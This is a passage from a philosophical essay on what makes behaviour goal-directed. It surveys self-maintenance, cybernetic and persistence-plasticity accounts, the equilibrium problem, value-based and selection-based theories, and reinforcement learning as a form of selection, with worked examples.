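The account depends on the idea of a *constraint*, something that channels a process without being changed by it while it lasts. The cylinder of a car engine is a constraint, because it makes burning fuel push a piston instead of expanding in all directions. But the engine doesn't make its cylinders. In an animal, the arteries channel the blood, and a single heartbeat leaves them unchanged. They wear over months, and the blood feeds the cells that repair them. A set of constraints has *closure* if each one depends on another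 in the set and helps to maintain another. An organism with closure still has to take in matter and energy from outside.

Closure also gives the parts their functions. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because only the pumping helps maintain the body, which in turn maintains the heart. A flame sustains itself in a sense, but it has no set of parts that rebuild one another. Nahas reports that the philosopher Carl Sachs sees closure as a way to answer Jonas's critique of cybernetics while staying within natural science.

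Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea from bodies to behaviour. They suggest that a habit keeps itself going, as a river deepens the bed that channels it. A single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but a web of habits that support one another can form an identity, which the agent's behaviour then maintains. The agent's goals are nested within that web. In their example, you want a ginger ale at a party. There is none in the fridge or the pantry, so you go to a shop and then to a café. If all of these fail, you look for a different way to satisfy the larger goal that the drink was meant to serve. The highest goal is to maintain the whole organisation of behaviour.

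Barandiaran and Rama use this picture to explain mistakes. In a well-known experiment, an adult hides a toy several times at place A, and an infant of eight to twelve months finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant often reaches for A again. They describe the error as a conflict between the habit of reaching for A and the goal of getting the toy. The infant fails by a standard within its own behaviour as well as by the experimenter's.

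On their account, behaviour is purposive only if it begins in relation to a goal and adjusts to obstacles, and if success or failure affects what the agent does next. A robot that stops when its task is complete may just have reached the end of its instructions, and the result may make no difference to it.

That is a better test than reaching a target, but a machine could pass much of it. A program can try another route after a failure, give up one subgoal for another, and move on when it succeeds. It would still fail at the top of the hierarchy, because its goals would not serve to maintain an organisation of its own. Most of the case against machines therefore rests on self-maintenance.

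Nahas reaches a similar conclusion by considering artefacts, whose purposes depend on someone else's. Even a stone you pick up to hammer in a tent peg has a function until you throw it away. He argues that studying such functions therefore can't explain what it is to be an agent.

The stone is a good example of a borrowed purpose. But even if all borrowed purposes come from agents, this doesn't tell us what sort of thing can be an agent. Breeders produced the sheepdog to herd sheep, but its hunger is still its own. Likewise, being made for engineers' ends does not by itself prevent a machine from having purposes of its own.

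### Goals that do the organism no good

If an organism's goal is to go on existing, goals that shorten its life need explaining. Nahas mentions smoking, self-harm, and salmon that swim upriver to spawn and die. Jonas's own example of a pilot steering a torpedo from inside it raises the same problem, because hitting the target would kill him. Whistling is a milder problem, since it usually does neither harm nor good.

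A defender could say that the salmon maintains its lineage by spawning. But then the lineage maintains itself, so the purpose would seem to belong to the lineage and not to the fish. Smoking might count as purposive because the habit sustains itself, which is how Barandiaran and two colleagues treated habits in a 2017 book. Nahas replies that you wave to a waiter to get his attention, not to make sure you can wave again. He also objects that the purpose would then belong to the habit instead of the smoker.

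Attributing goals to the whole web of habits deals with the second objection. Perhaps the pilot steers into the ship because he couldn't turn back and remain the person he takes himself to be. That is believable as psychology, but his death will end the web of habits along with his body, so it is strange to say that he dies to maintain it.

Nahas suggests a way out by separating what a thing must be like to have goals from what its goals are. Perhaps only things that have to keep themselves going can have purposes, but those purposes can be anything, including martyrdom. He himself proposes that organisms pursue a *way of life*. For example, spawning is part of a salmon's way of life even though it kills the salmon.

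This is much more plausible about salmon, but it weakens the argument against machines. The goal of continuing to exist was supposed to follow from the circle in which activity sustains existence, but the goal of whistling a tune doesn't follow from that circle. If purposes can be independent of survival, it is less clear why a thing must struggle to survive to have purposes.

### A machine that has to keep itself going

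Jonas's argument from need depends on what organisms do, not what they are made of, so a machine that did the same should have purposes too. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, which he called tortoises, that returned to a lighted hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. In a sense they acted from need. But a tortoise did not need power to continue existing, and it made none of its own parts.

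Closure requires much more, because the parts must keep rebuilding one another. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) note in *A Matter of Time* that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch. AI agents fall far short of this standard, since they run on hardware that people power and repair. López-Díaz and Gershenson nevertheless deny that internally grounded ends alone are enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

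On the present form of the view, then, a machine could have purposes of its own. Someone could insist that any self-producing machine would be alive, but then the claim that only living things have purposes of their own would be true partly by definition.

Autopoiesis may also be too broad a criterion for purpose. García-Valdecasas argues in *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) that some non-living processes have the defining features of autopoiesis. His example is autocatalysis, in which the product of a chemical reaction speeds up the reaction. If autopoiesis were enough for purpose, some mixtures of chemicals would have purposes.

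López-Díaz and Gershenson set a higher standard for agency, under which an agent must also anticipate possible futures and adjust its dealings with its surroundings accordingly. The need for prediction should exclude the chemicals, but the 1943 paper had already treated prediction as something animals and machines can share.

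## The view that goal-direction is flexible persistence towards an end state

The 1943 paper tied purpose to one mechanism, negative feedback. Over the next two decades, several philosophers of science kept the idea that animals and some machines behave in a common way, but no longer insisted that a single mechanism explained it. They cared whether a thing would still reach the same end if circumstances changed. *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) lists Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel among those who tried to analyse goals in terms that do not mention goals.

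As Tugby explains, these accounts also leave out history. Whether a system is goal-directed depends on how it is organised now, so a homing missile that formed by accident would still be goal-directed. A designer's intentions may explain why a missile exists, but using them to explain its goal would only explain one purpose in terms of another.

### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Sommerhoff defined a relation he called *directive correlation*. An action and the state of its surroundings are directively correlated with respect to an end if both vary with some earlier circumstance and would still have jointly produced the end had that circumstance been different within some range. Sommerhoff called this shared cause the *coenetic variable*, from the Greek for "common".

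Conant and Ashby (1970) illustrate the scheme in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. Suppose the bird crosses 30 metres away and the shot takes 0.1 seconds to get there. The hunter must aim ahead of the bird by the distance it will fly in that time, which is its speed multiplied by 0.1 seconds. Suppose also that the pellets cover 0.3 metres on either side of his point of aim, and that he can aim at most 2.5 metres ahead.

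| Bird's speed (metres a second) | Distance it flies (metres) | Hunter's lead (metres) | Hunter | Gun clamped with a lead of 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | hits | misses |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | hits | hits |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | hits | misses |
| 30 | 3.0 | 2.5 | misses | misses |

The coenetic variable is the bird's speed just before the shot. It determines where the bird will be and, because the hunter sees the bird, how far ahead he aims. His aim matches the bird's position at any speed up to 25 metres a second, and the spread of the pellets lets him hit slightly faster birds. The clamped gun hits every bird that flies at between 12 and 18 metres a second, but there is no directive correlation because its lead does not depend on the bird's speed.

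Nothing corrects the shot after it leaves the barrel, so directive correlation also covers the snake's uncorrected strike, which was an awkward case for the 1943 paper. It also gives a sensible answer about the machine that someone sets to run into a lamp. The lamp's position influences the machine's heading only because a person looked at the lamp. The correlation therefore holds for the person and the machine together, and it ends once the machine has set off, because moving the lamp after that will not turn the machine.

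Conant and Ashby treat correction by error as a special case of the scheme, in which the regulator detects a disturbance through the damage it does. They consider this a primitive method, because an error has to occur before anything can correct it. Their example is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. A thermometer in the cow's brain shows the temperature rising without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. If the cow relied on error alone, its brain would have to cool before its muscles and liver produced more heat.

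### Braithwaite's plasticity

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite defined plastic behaviour without referring to the shared cause. A system's *variancy*, in his account, is the set of outside conditions under which it would reach the end from a given initial state. Its behaviour is *plastic* if the variancy has more than one member, and the larger the variancy, the more plastic the behaviour.

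Suppose a ship may hold its course, turn left or turn right, and the current may run north or south, giving six combinations. A homing torpedo might hit the ship in five of them and miss only when the ship turns left and the current carries the torpedo away from it. A shell aimed along the ship's present course hits in the two combinations where the ship holds that course, because the current doesn't affect a shell in the air. It would be odd to call the shell slightly plastic because it hits in two combinations, so the count should include only conditions that affect how the system gets to its end.

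That restriction is important because anything would otherwise have a large variancy. The shell, for example, also hits whatever the ship's cook is making. The clamped gun is a more awkward case, since the bird's speed clearly affects whether the shot hits. The gun hits birds flying at between 12 and 18 metres a second because its pellets spread, not because it adjusts. Sommerhoff excludes it by requiring the action to vary, whereas Braithwaite has to say that the bird's speed changes the bird's path but not the shot's.

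Braithwaite thought that we usually learn a system's variancy from its past successes, which is why Scheffler used the example of a cat at an empty mouse hole against him.

### Nagel's directively organised system

Nagel's account in *The Structure of Science* (1961) gives more detail about what happens inside a goal-directed system. He described a system by its *state variables*, quantities that together determine whether it is in the end state. The system is *directively organised* if, when a change in one variable would by itself take it out of that state, the others change to compensate, at least within limits.

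A person's body temperature, for example, stays at 37°C as long as the body produces heat as fast as it loses it. The rate of heat loss is roughly the difference between 37°C and the air temperature, multiplied by a number that depends on how wide the blood vessels in the skin are. The figures below are illustrative.

| Situation | Air (°C) | Watts lost per degree | Heat lost (watts) | Heat produced (watts) | Balance |
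|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm room | 27 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Cold room, no response | 17 | 10 | 200 | 100 | −100 |
| Vessels narrow | 17 | 7 | 140 | 100 | −40 |
| Vessels narrow and muscles shiver | 17 | 7 | 140 | 140 | 0 |

The cold air is the disturbance, and the narrowed vessels and shivering compensate for it. Other combinations would also work. If the vessels narrowed only enough to reduce heat loss to 8 watts per degree, the body would lose 160 watts, and harder shivering could make up the difference.

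Nagel added an *independence condition*, which requires that, within certain limits, any value of one state variable be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. For example, cold air and wide blood vessels can occur together, as they do when a general anaesthetic suppresses the body's responses. The laws of nature alone do not guarantee that the vessels will narrow in cold air, because narrowing also requires working nerves.

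In later work Nagel described goal-directed behaviour by two features, and most writers on the subject have followed him. *Persistence* is returning to a course after a disturbance. *Plasticity*, a word Braithwaite used in a similar sense, is reaching the same end from different starting points or by different routes.

Persistence may not be necessary for having a goal. The cat that would leave the mouse hole for salmon is one example. Tugby recounts another, which Lowell Nissen raised against Nagel in 1981, of a man who intends to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle as soon as he tried.

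Tugby compares such cases to a live electric wire attached to a device that cuts the power the instant anything touches it. No current would flow if you touched the wire, yet the wire is live until you do. He suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property of a system, one that usually leads to persistence but is not the same thing. That would account for the man who strains his muscle, but it gives up on explaining goals in other terms.

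### The marble in the bowl

A more common complaint is that these accounts count too many things as goal-directed. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom. Its behaviour is plastic, because it returns from any side, and persistent, because it returns after every push. It even seems to meet Sommerhoff's definition, because the push determines both how far the marble goes and how strongly gravity pulls it back, and a gentler push would also have ended with the marble at the bottom. The same is true of a pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the task of excluding such things the *equilibrium problem*.

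Nagel himself saw that if we accept that marbles and pendulums have goals, nearly every process will count as goal-directed and the concept will no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that a broken system would then have the wrong goal, which is much the same problem that Barandiaran and Rama found with attractors.

It also doesn't help to say that a system has a goal only if people care where it ends up. There are surely undiscovered organisms that pursue food without anyone caring where they end up. And someone could care a great deal whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl, but the marble still wouldn't have a goal.

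Nagel's answer was the independence condition. Gravity pulls a one-kilogram pendulum bob back with a force of about 1.7 newtons when the bob is 10 degrees to the side, and about 3.4 newtons at 20 degrees. The angle determines the force, so this bob cannot be at 20 degrees with a pull of 1.7 newtons. In the body, by contrast, the air temperature does not determine the width of the blood vessels.

In a healthy body, the disturbance more or less determines the compensating change, so a system that compensates well fails a test that requires the two to be independent. Nagel therefore revised the condition in 1977 to require independence apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. He illustrated this with Watt's governor, whose arms can have any spread at any engine speed unless the governor is connected to the engine.

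Bedau replies that the marble's balance also depends on how the system is put together, because the marble no longer returns to the middle if you shatter the bowl.

This reply seems too quick. After the governor is unhitched, the engine still has a speed and the arms still have a spread, but one no longer follows the other. The bowl and marble have no two quantities that could be separated in this way, because the marble's position on the slope determines both its distance from the middle and how hard gravity pulls it back. Breaking the bowl removes the slope, but it does not disconnect a part that was responding to the marble's position.

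Bedau also tries several other ways of strengthening the account. One is to require that a goal-directed system have at least two independent restoring forces. The mammalian system that keeps blood at about 90% water has two, since the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. But a steel pendulum bob with a magnet underneath also has two, gravity and the magnet. Requiring the two forces to work together excludes the pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds to the blood and not to the other.

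Requiring the causal connections to be complicated does not solve the problem, because a pendulum can meet that requirement without being goal-directed. Bedau imagines a steel bob that hangs on a rubber band above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The temperature around the band, and so its length, depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

He is right that complexity is not enough, but his contraption is complicated in the wrong place. The traffic affects the length of the band, and nothing on the bridge responds to the bob being off centre. If an engineer added a light sensor that detected where the bob was and switched on magnets to push it back, the result would be a servomechanism, and calling it goal-directed would be no stranger than calling a torpedo goal-directed. Nagel's condition seems to require that one part of the system registers a disturbance,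 or its cause, and another part acts against it.

This reading lets Nagel exclude the marble, but it moves him partway back towards the cybernetic picture of sensors and corrections. It also leaves some cases unclear. Bicarbonate dissolved in the blood takes up added acid, which helps keep the blood's acidity steady. The process involves no sensor, and the same reaction happens in a beaker. Yet most physiologists would say that it helps the body achieve something, and hardly anyone would say that of the beaker.

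### Does a goal have to be good for something?

Bedau thinks the other accounts miss the kind of difference that exists between the blood and the beaker. In his view, a system that merely tends towards equilibrium is not goal-directed if its behaviour is of no value to anything. A woodpecker itself benefits from finding grubs, but when a steam engine runs at a steady speed, the people who use it benefit and the engine does not. The good may therefore belong to the system, to its user, or to an organism that contains it.

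Bedau tests the idea by adding a beneficiary to the marble and bowl. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance has a marble-like object resting at the bottom of a bowl-like one. (Lobsters have something similar, a small sac in which grains of sand press on sensitive hairs.) He also imagines people who put a marble in a bowl to find out how stable the surface under the bowl is. In both cases the marble moves exactly as before, but now it has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system.

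Bedau rejects the suggestion that the creature's complexity, rather than the benefit, makes the difference. He argues that a solar system with many planets, rings and moons could also contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither would have a goal.

This shows that value matters to function, but it is less clear whether value also matters to goals. When someone uses a marble to test a table, the person has a goal and the marble is useful for reaching it, just as a paperweight is useful for keeping papers on a desk. Neither object needs to be pursuing anything.

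Some systems also pursue something although nobody benefits. Rosenblueth and Wiener give the example of a weapon that attacks innocent people against its designer's wishes. It chases its victims as persistently as it would have chased the intended target. Bedau could reply that homing weapons usually serve somebody. But then the value would belong to the type of weapon, and he would have to explain why the type matters more than what this particular weapon is doing.

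Some processes are beneficial without having a goal. Water from many springs runs down a hillside, goes round the rocks in its way and reaches a meadow, where it helps the grass grow. Few people would say that the water runs downhill in order to water the grass. Bedau asks for "an appropriate role for value", which lets him exclude this case, but he does not say exactly what the role is. An obvious suggestion is that the benefit must help explain why the behaviour occurs, which is close to what the philosopher Larry Wright found missing from the accounts of Braithwaite and Nagel.

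Bedau's use of values in a scientific concept will draw objections from some readers, but he points out that he does not mean moral values. Water is good for a plant if the plant has interests of its own and water promotes them, whatever anyone else thinks of the plant, and biologists can observe whether a plant is healthy. Water also keeps a whirlpool in a draining bath going, but he denies that it is good for the whirlpool, which has no interests. He admits that explaining why plants have interests and whirlpools do not would take a theory of value. This leaves a large gap in his account, because the plant differs from the whirlpool in just the way that the woodpecker was supposed to differ from the marble.

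### Measures and fields

In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Duke University biologists Lee and McShea (2020) postpone the search for a definition of goal-directedness and measure persistence and plasticity instead. They define persistence as how much more likely than chance a thing is to move towards its goal after a disturbance. They measure plasticity by comparing how much the thing's path lengthens as it starts further from the goal with how much a straight path would lengthen.

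They applied both measures to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a gradient of heat. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. This usefully corrects Nagel, who treated it as a single property that a system either has or lacks. Measuring the components separately would let a biologist ask, for example, whether a drug makes bacteria less persistent without making them less plastic.

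The measures do not solve the equilibrium problem, and Lee and McShea do not claim that they do. Someone has to decide what the goal is before measuring anything. A marble sinking slowly through syrup to the bottom of a bowl would score almost perfectly on both measures.

Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock also have a theory about where persistence and plasticity come from. According to *field theory*, a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger structure, the field, which directs it. A dung beetle that has made a ball of dung must leave the pile in a straight line before other beetles steal the ball. Babcock and McShea argue in *Agency as Internal Control* that the polarised light of the sky directs the beetle. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view upwards, the beetles could not find their way from the pile.

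The theory explains how a goal-directed system recovers from error, which Nagel's definitions only describe. A beetle that relied on a stored sequence of steps would go wrong after its first stumble, but a beetle guided by a light can recover because the light is still there wherever it stumbles to. Babcock and McShea explain embryos similarly: chemical gradients much larger than any cell nudge a straying cell back to its proper course. They think genes could not do this alone, since genes carry no information about where in the body the cell is.

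Babcock and McShea accept the answer to the equilibrium problem that Nagel wanted to avoid. They count a rock falling down a well as goal-directed, though only minimally, because gravity directs it to the bottom. The rock lacks *agency*, which they explain as control by fields inside the thing itself. When a rip current carries a swimmer away from the shore, she is goal-directed but isn't acting as an agent. She would be an agent if she swam out to escape noisy children, because her wish for quiet, a pattern of activity in her brain, would direct her muscles. Agency in this sense also comes in degrees, and a hurricane has a little, since its overall rotation directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it.

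Drawing the line at agency instead of goals is a reasonable response, but the term "goal-directed" then distinguishes very little. Explaining how a torpedo differs from a falling rock now requires an account of agency, and the account given groups hurricanes with bacteria.

The theory's bigger problem is that a field does not determine a goal. Honeybees and desert ants also steer by polarised light, but they use it to get home. Under the same sky, a beetle moves away from the dung and an ant returns to its nest, so the difference must lie in the insects. Babcock and McShea agree that internal mechanisms are necessary and that their theory does not predict which things will show goal-directed behaviour. They deny that those mechanisms guide the beetle, because only the sky provides information about which way it is facing. But a car's speedometer likewise provides information about its speed,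 and the cruise control still needs a setting before it can use that information to control the car.

For the second swimmer, Babcock and McShea do put the source of direction inside her. It is her wish for quiet, which they call a field. The wish may well be a large pattern of neural activity that controls smaller ones. But that doesn't explain what makes it a wish for quiet rather than, say, for deeper water, which would have sent her the same way.

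### Actions that can be mistakes

A marble cannot make a mistake. If chewing gum stops it halfway up the side of a bowl, nothing has gone wrong for the marble. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), philosophers, psychologists and biologists in Reading and Manchester, start from this kind of difference between things that can make mistakes and things that can't. In *Mistakes in action*, they describe goal-directed activity as action that can succeed or fail, come too early or too late, and be correct or mistaken.

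Proponents of this view want to describe goal-directed activity before anyone explains it. Birds might build nests by following simple rules, or they might need memory and learning. Biologists have to find out which, and a philosopher who made one of these mechanisms part of the definition of goal-direction would be settling that question in advance. Hill and colleagues raise the same objection to definitions that require beliefs and desires, or a genetic program.

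Their main example is blood clotting. An injury to a blood vessel indirectly activates platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot. The injury exposes collagen, and the platelets respond to a short repeated sequence of three amino acids in the collagen. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a *marker*, a physical thing that indicates something else to which the organism may need to respond. Injuries vary enormously, but the sequence is always the same and easy for a receptor to detect.

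Markers can also stop an action. The point of eating is to get nutrients to the tissues, but that often takes hours. An animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. Real animals stop much earlier, partly because their stomachs stretch.

Because an organism responds to the marker, it can respond even when the thing the marker usually indicates is absent. The same collagen sequence occurs in the fatty deposits of a diseased artery, where platelets may form a clot that blocks the artery even though there is no wound. Other organisms exploit such mistaken responses. The Venus flytrap, for example, attracts flies with an odour like that of food.

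This improves on accounts based on persistence and plasticity, which have trouble explaining failure. It also allows another description of the torpedo that turned towards a noisemaker. Powers's view of control implied that the torpedo was only ever pursuing a sound. If the sound is a marker for a ship, the torpedo was pursuing a ship and made a mistake.

But we can say this only if we already know that the torpedo's goal was a ship. Hill and colleagues define a marker as standing for an entity towards which the organism's behaviour is directed, with respect to some goal. The definition therefore uses the idea of goal-direction, which Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel were trying to explain. Biologists can still use it as a working description, but we cannot use it to determine what the goal is when that is in dispute, as it was with Scheffler's cat.

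We also cannot tell from the chemistry whether a clot is a mistake. Hill and colleagues stress that a marker's physical structure is arbitrary, in that a quite different molecule would do if it indicated injury as reliably, and that animals can learn new markers by association. Platelets behave in much the same way in a cut vessel and in a diseased artery. To call the clot in the diseased artery a mistake, we need a standard, and Hill and colleagues use what the organism needs to survive.

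Survival is a plausible standard for blood clotting, though some goals, such as those of self-sacrificing animals, do not extend the organism's life. The standard does not work for a torpedo, because finding the ship does not benefit it.

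## The view that purposes come from a history of selection

One can also judge whether a blood clot is a mistake by the animal's ancestry, rather than by its survival. Platelets respond to collagen today because clots sealed wounds in earlier animals and so helped them survive to reproduce. On this view, the purpose of clotting is to seal wounds because that effect explains why animals have platelets that clot. A clot where there is no wound is therefore a mistake, even if it does no harm.

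Philosophers developed this idea into a theory of purpose in the 1970s and 1980s. Biologists had already tried to combine natural selection with ideas from cybernetics.

### Pittendrigh's new word

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested that his colleagues call end-directed systems "teleonomic" instead of "teleological". Nahas quotes his remark that engineers who built end-seeking machines had "sanctified the use of teleological jargon", and a letter in which he told Ernst Mayr that the 1943 paper had strongly affected his thinking. In a passage that Information Philosopher reproduces, he explained that he wanted a word for the end-directedness of a respectable mechanism that would not imply that the end causes anything. (The psychologist Floyd Allport had used "teleonomic" in 1937 to describe people by what they seem to be trying to do, but there is no evidence that Pittendrigh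 knew this.)

Pittendrigh's main point was that describing something by its goal is different from explaining it by its goal. Suppose a turtle crawls up a beach to lay her eggs. He thought an observer could recognise this goal by watching her, without knowing anything about her ancestry. But laying the eggs doesn't explain the crawl, because it happens afterwards. To explain her behaviour, a biologist would have to find the origin of the inherited information that organises it, and Pittendrigh thought that origin could only be natural selection.

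Hennig (2011) defends this separation in *Teleonomy*. Biologists had to notice that behaviour was directed at an end before they could ask whether selection explained it, and the description should still hold if they later change the explanation. This is a difficulty for anyone who defines purpose by selection, since Aristotle recognised ends in animals without knowing about natural selection. The difficulty is not decisive, though, because people also recognised water for thousands of years before chemists discovered what it is made of.

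Pittendrigh's account fails to identify what makes a description of this kind true. He held that anything organised, including an army or a room, is directed at an end, but as Nahas points out, he never explained why. *The Role of Teleonomy in Evolution* similarly criticises biologists of the period for accepting teleonomy only as a description and neglecting its significance for theory.

### Mayr's program

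Mayr took up the word but, as *Goal attributions in biology* notes, defined it differently from Pittendrigh. In 1974 he called a process teleonomic if it "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". A program, in his sense, is a material thing that exists before the process starts. The DNA in a fertilised egg, for example, is there before the embryo grows, so nothing in the future has to cause anything in the present.

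Mayr thought negative feedback was not enough for purpose, because it does not determine the goal. Someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, and feedback then keeps the room at that temperature. He thought the genetic program sets an organism's goal. In an interview for Web of Stories, he distinguished goal-directed processes from *teleomatic* ones, such as a stone falling to the floor or a red-hot piece of iron cooling to room temperature. Teleomatic processes also have end points, but only because of universal laws such as gravitation.

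Mayr wrote in 1961 that an individual's purposive action, insofar as it depends on the genetic code, is no more or less purposive than the action of a suitably programmed computer. *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153* (1993), from a mailing list, reproduces the passage.

Mayr kept history out of the definition, however. Natural selection had shaped the program, but he called the program's origin "an entirely independent matter". He pointed out that selection favors what has already succeeded and does not work toward a future goal. He feared that defining goals by adaptation would make evolution itself seem to have a goal. Mayr therefore counted an embryo's growth as goal-directed, but not the evolution that produced its program.

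Nahas argues that Pittendrigh and Mayr both credited cybernetics but did not keep the most distinctive features of the 1943 account. The 1943 paper compared how animals and machines behave towards a target. Pittendrigh replaced this with a loose comparison between organised things of any kind. Mayr compared DNA with a computer program, which puts the source of the goal in one part of the organism. On this reading, they shared with the 1943 paper mainly the wish to avoid backward causation.

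Nahas is right about Mayr, whose account depends on the internal organisation that the behaviouristic method ignored. Pittendrigh broke less completely with the 1943 paper, because he also thought observers could recognise ends by watching.

Nahas further argues that the program cannot give organisms purposes of their own. People write computer programs to serve their own ends, so a program's purpose is extrinsic. If the genome is such a program, its purpose must come from whatever wrote it. In 1993 Pittendrigh identified the programmer as "Darwin's Demon", a personification of natural selection. Nahas concludes that, since no such demon exists, the organism's purpose is also only a metaphor.

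One possible solution is to attribute a purpose to evolution itself. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace compared natural selection to the governor of a steam engine, which on the cybernetic view would make selection purposive. But Falk (1981) argues in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution* that evolution is neither a negative feedback system nor a teleological process. The alternative is to show how a process without purposes can produce things that have them.

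### Wright's formula

The American philosopher Larry Wright offered a way to do this in the 1970s. Koons (1998) gives the formula and traces it to a 1964 book by Charles Taylor, who is not the Richard Taylor who criticised Wiener. Behaviour B occurs for the sake of a goal G if and only if:

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G.

Stalking through long grass tends to flatten the grass and bring a cat closer to mice. Cats stalk because it brings them closer to mice, and the flattened grass is a side effect.

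The second condition also excludes the pendulum. Its swinging tends to bring it to rest at the bottom, so it meets the first condition. But a bob released from one side would still swing down without friction or air, even though it would then never come to rest, so the tendency of swinging to bring it to rest isn't why it swings.

The formula requires only a tendency to reach the goal, so the goal may never be reached. A cat waits at an empty mouse hole because waiting at mouse holes tends to catch mice. The tendency can even be slight. Hardly any sperm cells reach an egg, but sperm cells that swim exist because a few did.

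The word "because" is still puzzling, since the catch comes after the crouch. But earlier crouches by this cat or its ancestors ended in catches, and those catches can help cause today's crouch. *Selected-effect* theories make this explicit by defining a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier examples of the trait. On this view, a heart too damaged to pump is still supposed to pump, because earlier hearts were selected for pumping. Millikan, in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, extends the idea to the mind, treating the categories of psychology as functions determined by evolutionary history rather than by present dispositions.

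This answers Nahas's argument about the demon. Clotting can have persisted because it sealed wounds even if natural selection has no purposes. Nahas considers the position that selection can give purposes without having any, and calls it either incoherent or such a distortion of teleology that it eliminates the concept. The charge of incoherence seems too strong, since the formula is clear enough to apply. It is fairer to ask whether the formula still captures what people mean by a purpose.

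*Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior* (1983) argues that Wright's analysis does not fit all goal-directed behavior, partly because people can pursue impossible goals. For centuries, geometers tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible. Nothing the geometers did tended to produce such a square, so their work fails Wright's first condition, although squaring the circle was plainly their goal.

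A defender could reply that people who tried to square the circle used methods that had solved other problems. That would give them the goal of solving geometrical problems, but not of squaring the circle. It seems better to say that they acted because they *believed* their methods might work, as Richard Taylor would have said. The formula then covers cats and sperm cells, but human intentions need a separate account.

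### Swampman and the leaking hose

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact replica of a living man. Suppose this "Swampman" is thirsty and reaches for a glass of water. His hand drifts to the left, and he corrects it.

He has a purpose by the 1943 account, because error controls his movement. He also has one by Mayr's account, because his cells contain the same DNA as the original man's and Mayr treated the DNA's origin as irrelevant. Barandiaran and Rama's account gives the same result, because it depends on how a system maintains itself now. But nothing about him exists because of what it did in the past, so his reaching has no purpose by a selected-effect theory.

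Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, accepts a conclusion of this kind, arguing that agency requires a history of learning and that such a replica would not immediately be an agent. This is easier to accept because Swampman could soon acquire that history. If reaching for a glass gets him water, and he reaches for the next glass because of that, his second reach has the required history. But the two reaches might look exactly alike, and it is strange that only the second should have a purpose.

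The historical view is more convincing about the functions of Swampman's organs than about his goals. One might well be unsure whether his heart is *supposed* to pump, since no heart of his kind has pumped before, but it is much harder to believe that he isn't trying to get the water.

Accidental processes that keep themselves going create the opposite problem. Butlin recounts a 1976 example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a hose leaks poisonous gas that overcomes anyone who tries to mend it. The leak tends to disable repairers and persists because it does, so it seems to meet both of Wright's conditions. Yet nobody thinks the hose leaks in order to disable them.

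Requiring that a thing be selected over alternatives would exclude the single hose, but not every case like it. Suppose a factory has a hundred leaking hoses, half carrying a harmless gas and half a poisonous one. After a month, the workers have mended all the harmless leaks, and only the poisonous ones are left. These leaks have been selected over the others because of their effects, but they still have no purpose.

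Butlin reports that Nicholas Shea responds by naming the processes that count instead of defending a more restrictive general theory. These include natural selection and learning from feedback, because both build complex systems that can bring about outcomes robustly. This sensibly excludes the hose, but robustness is close to what Braithwaite and Nagel meant by plasticity and persistence. If Shea needs robustness to decide which histories count, his account does not explain purposes by history alone.

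### Training as selection

The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that learning through reward is a kind of selection, in which successful responses are repeated and unsuccessful ones die out. Ringen argues in *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* that some behaviour learned this way is goal-directed under Wright's analysis. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, applies Skinner's idea to *reinforcement learning*, in which a computer system learns from a numerical reward.

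There is a mathematical version of the comparison. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) reports that one model of reinforcement learning, when its steps become very small, turns into the *replicator equation* of evolutionary game theory. If *x* is the share of occasions on which a learner chooses an action, *f* is the action's payoff and *a* is the average payoff, then:

rate of change of *x* = *x* × (*f* − *a*)

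An action that pays better than average becomes more common, just as a type of organism does when it reproduces more than average.

Butlin explains how a common method, *Q-learning*, can favour actions whose reward comes later. Suppose that a system plays a simple game in which it can take a coin worth 2 points, which ends the round, or a key worth nothing. The key lets it open a chest worth 10 points. The system estimates the value of each action and, whenever it acts, corrects the estimate by a fraction of this error:

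error = reward + 0.9 × (best estimate for the next action) − old estimate

The factor 0.9 makes later rewards count slightly less. If the system corrects each estimate by half the error and happens to choose the key in the first three rounds, its estimates change as follows.

| After round | Value of taking the key | Value of opening the chest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
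| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

After two rounds, the key's estimate is already higher than the coin's can ever be. With more practice, the estimates approach 9 for the key and 10 for the chest. The system then takes the key because doing so has led to opening the chest, which meets Wright's second condition.

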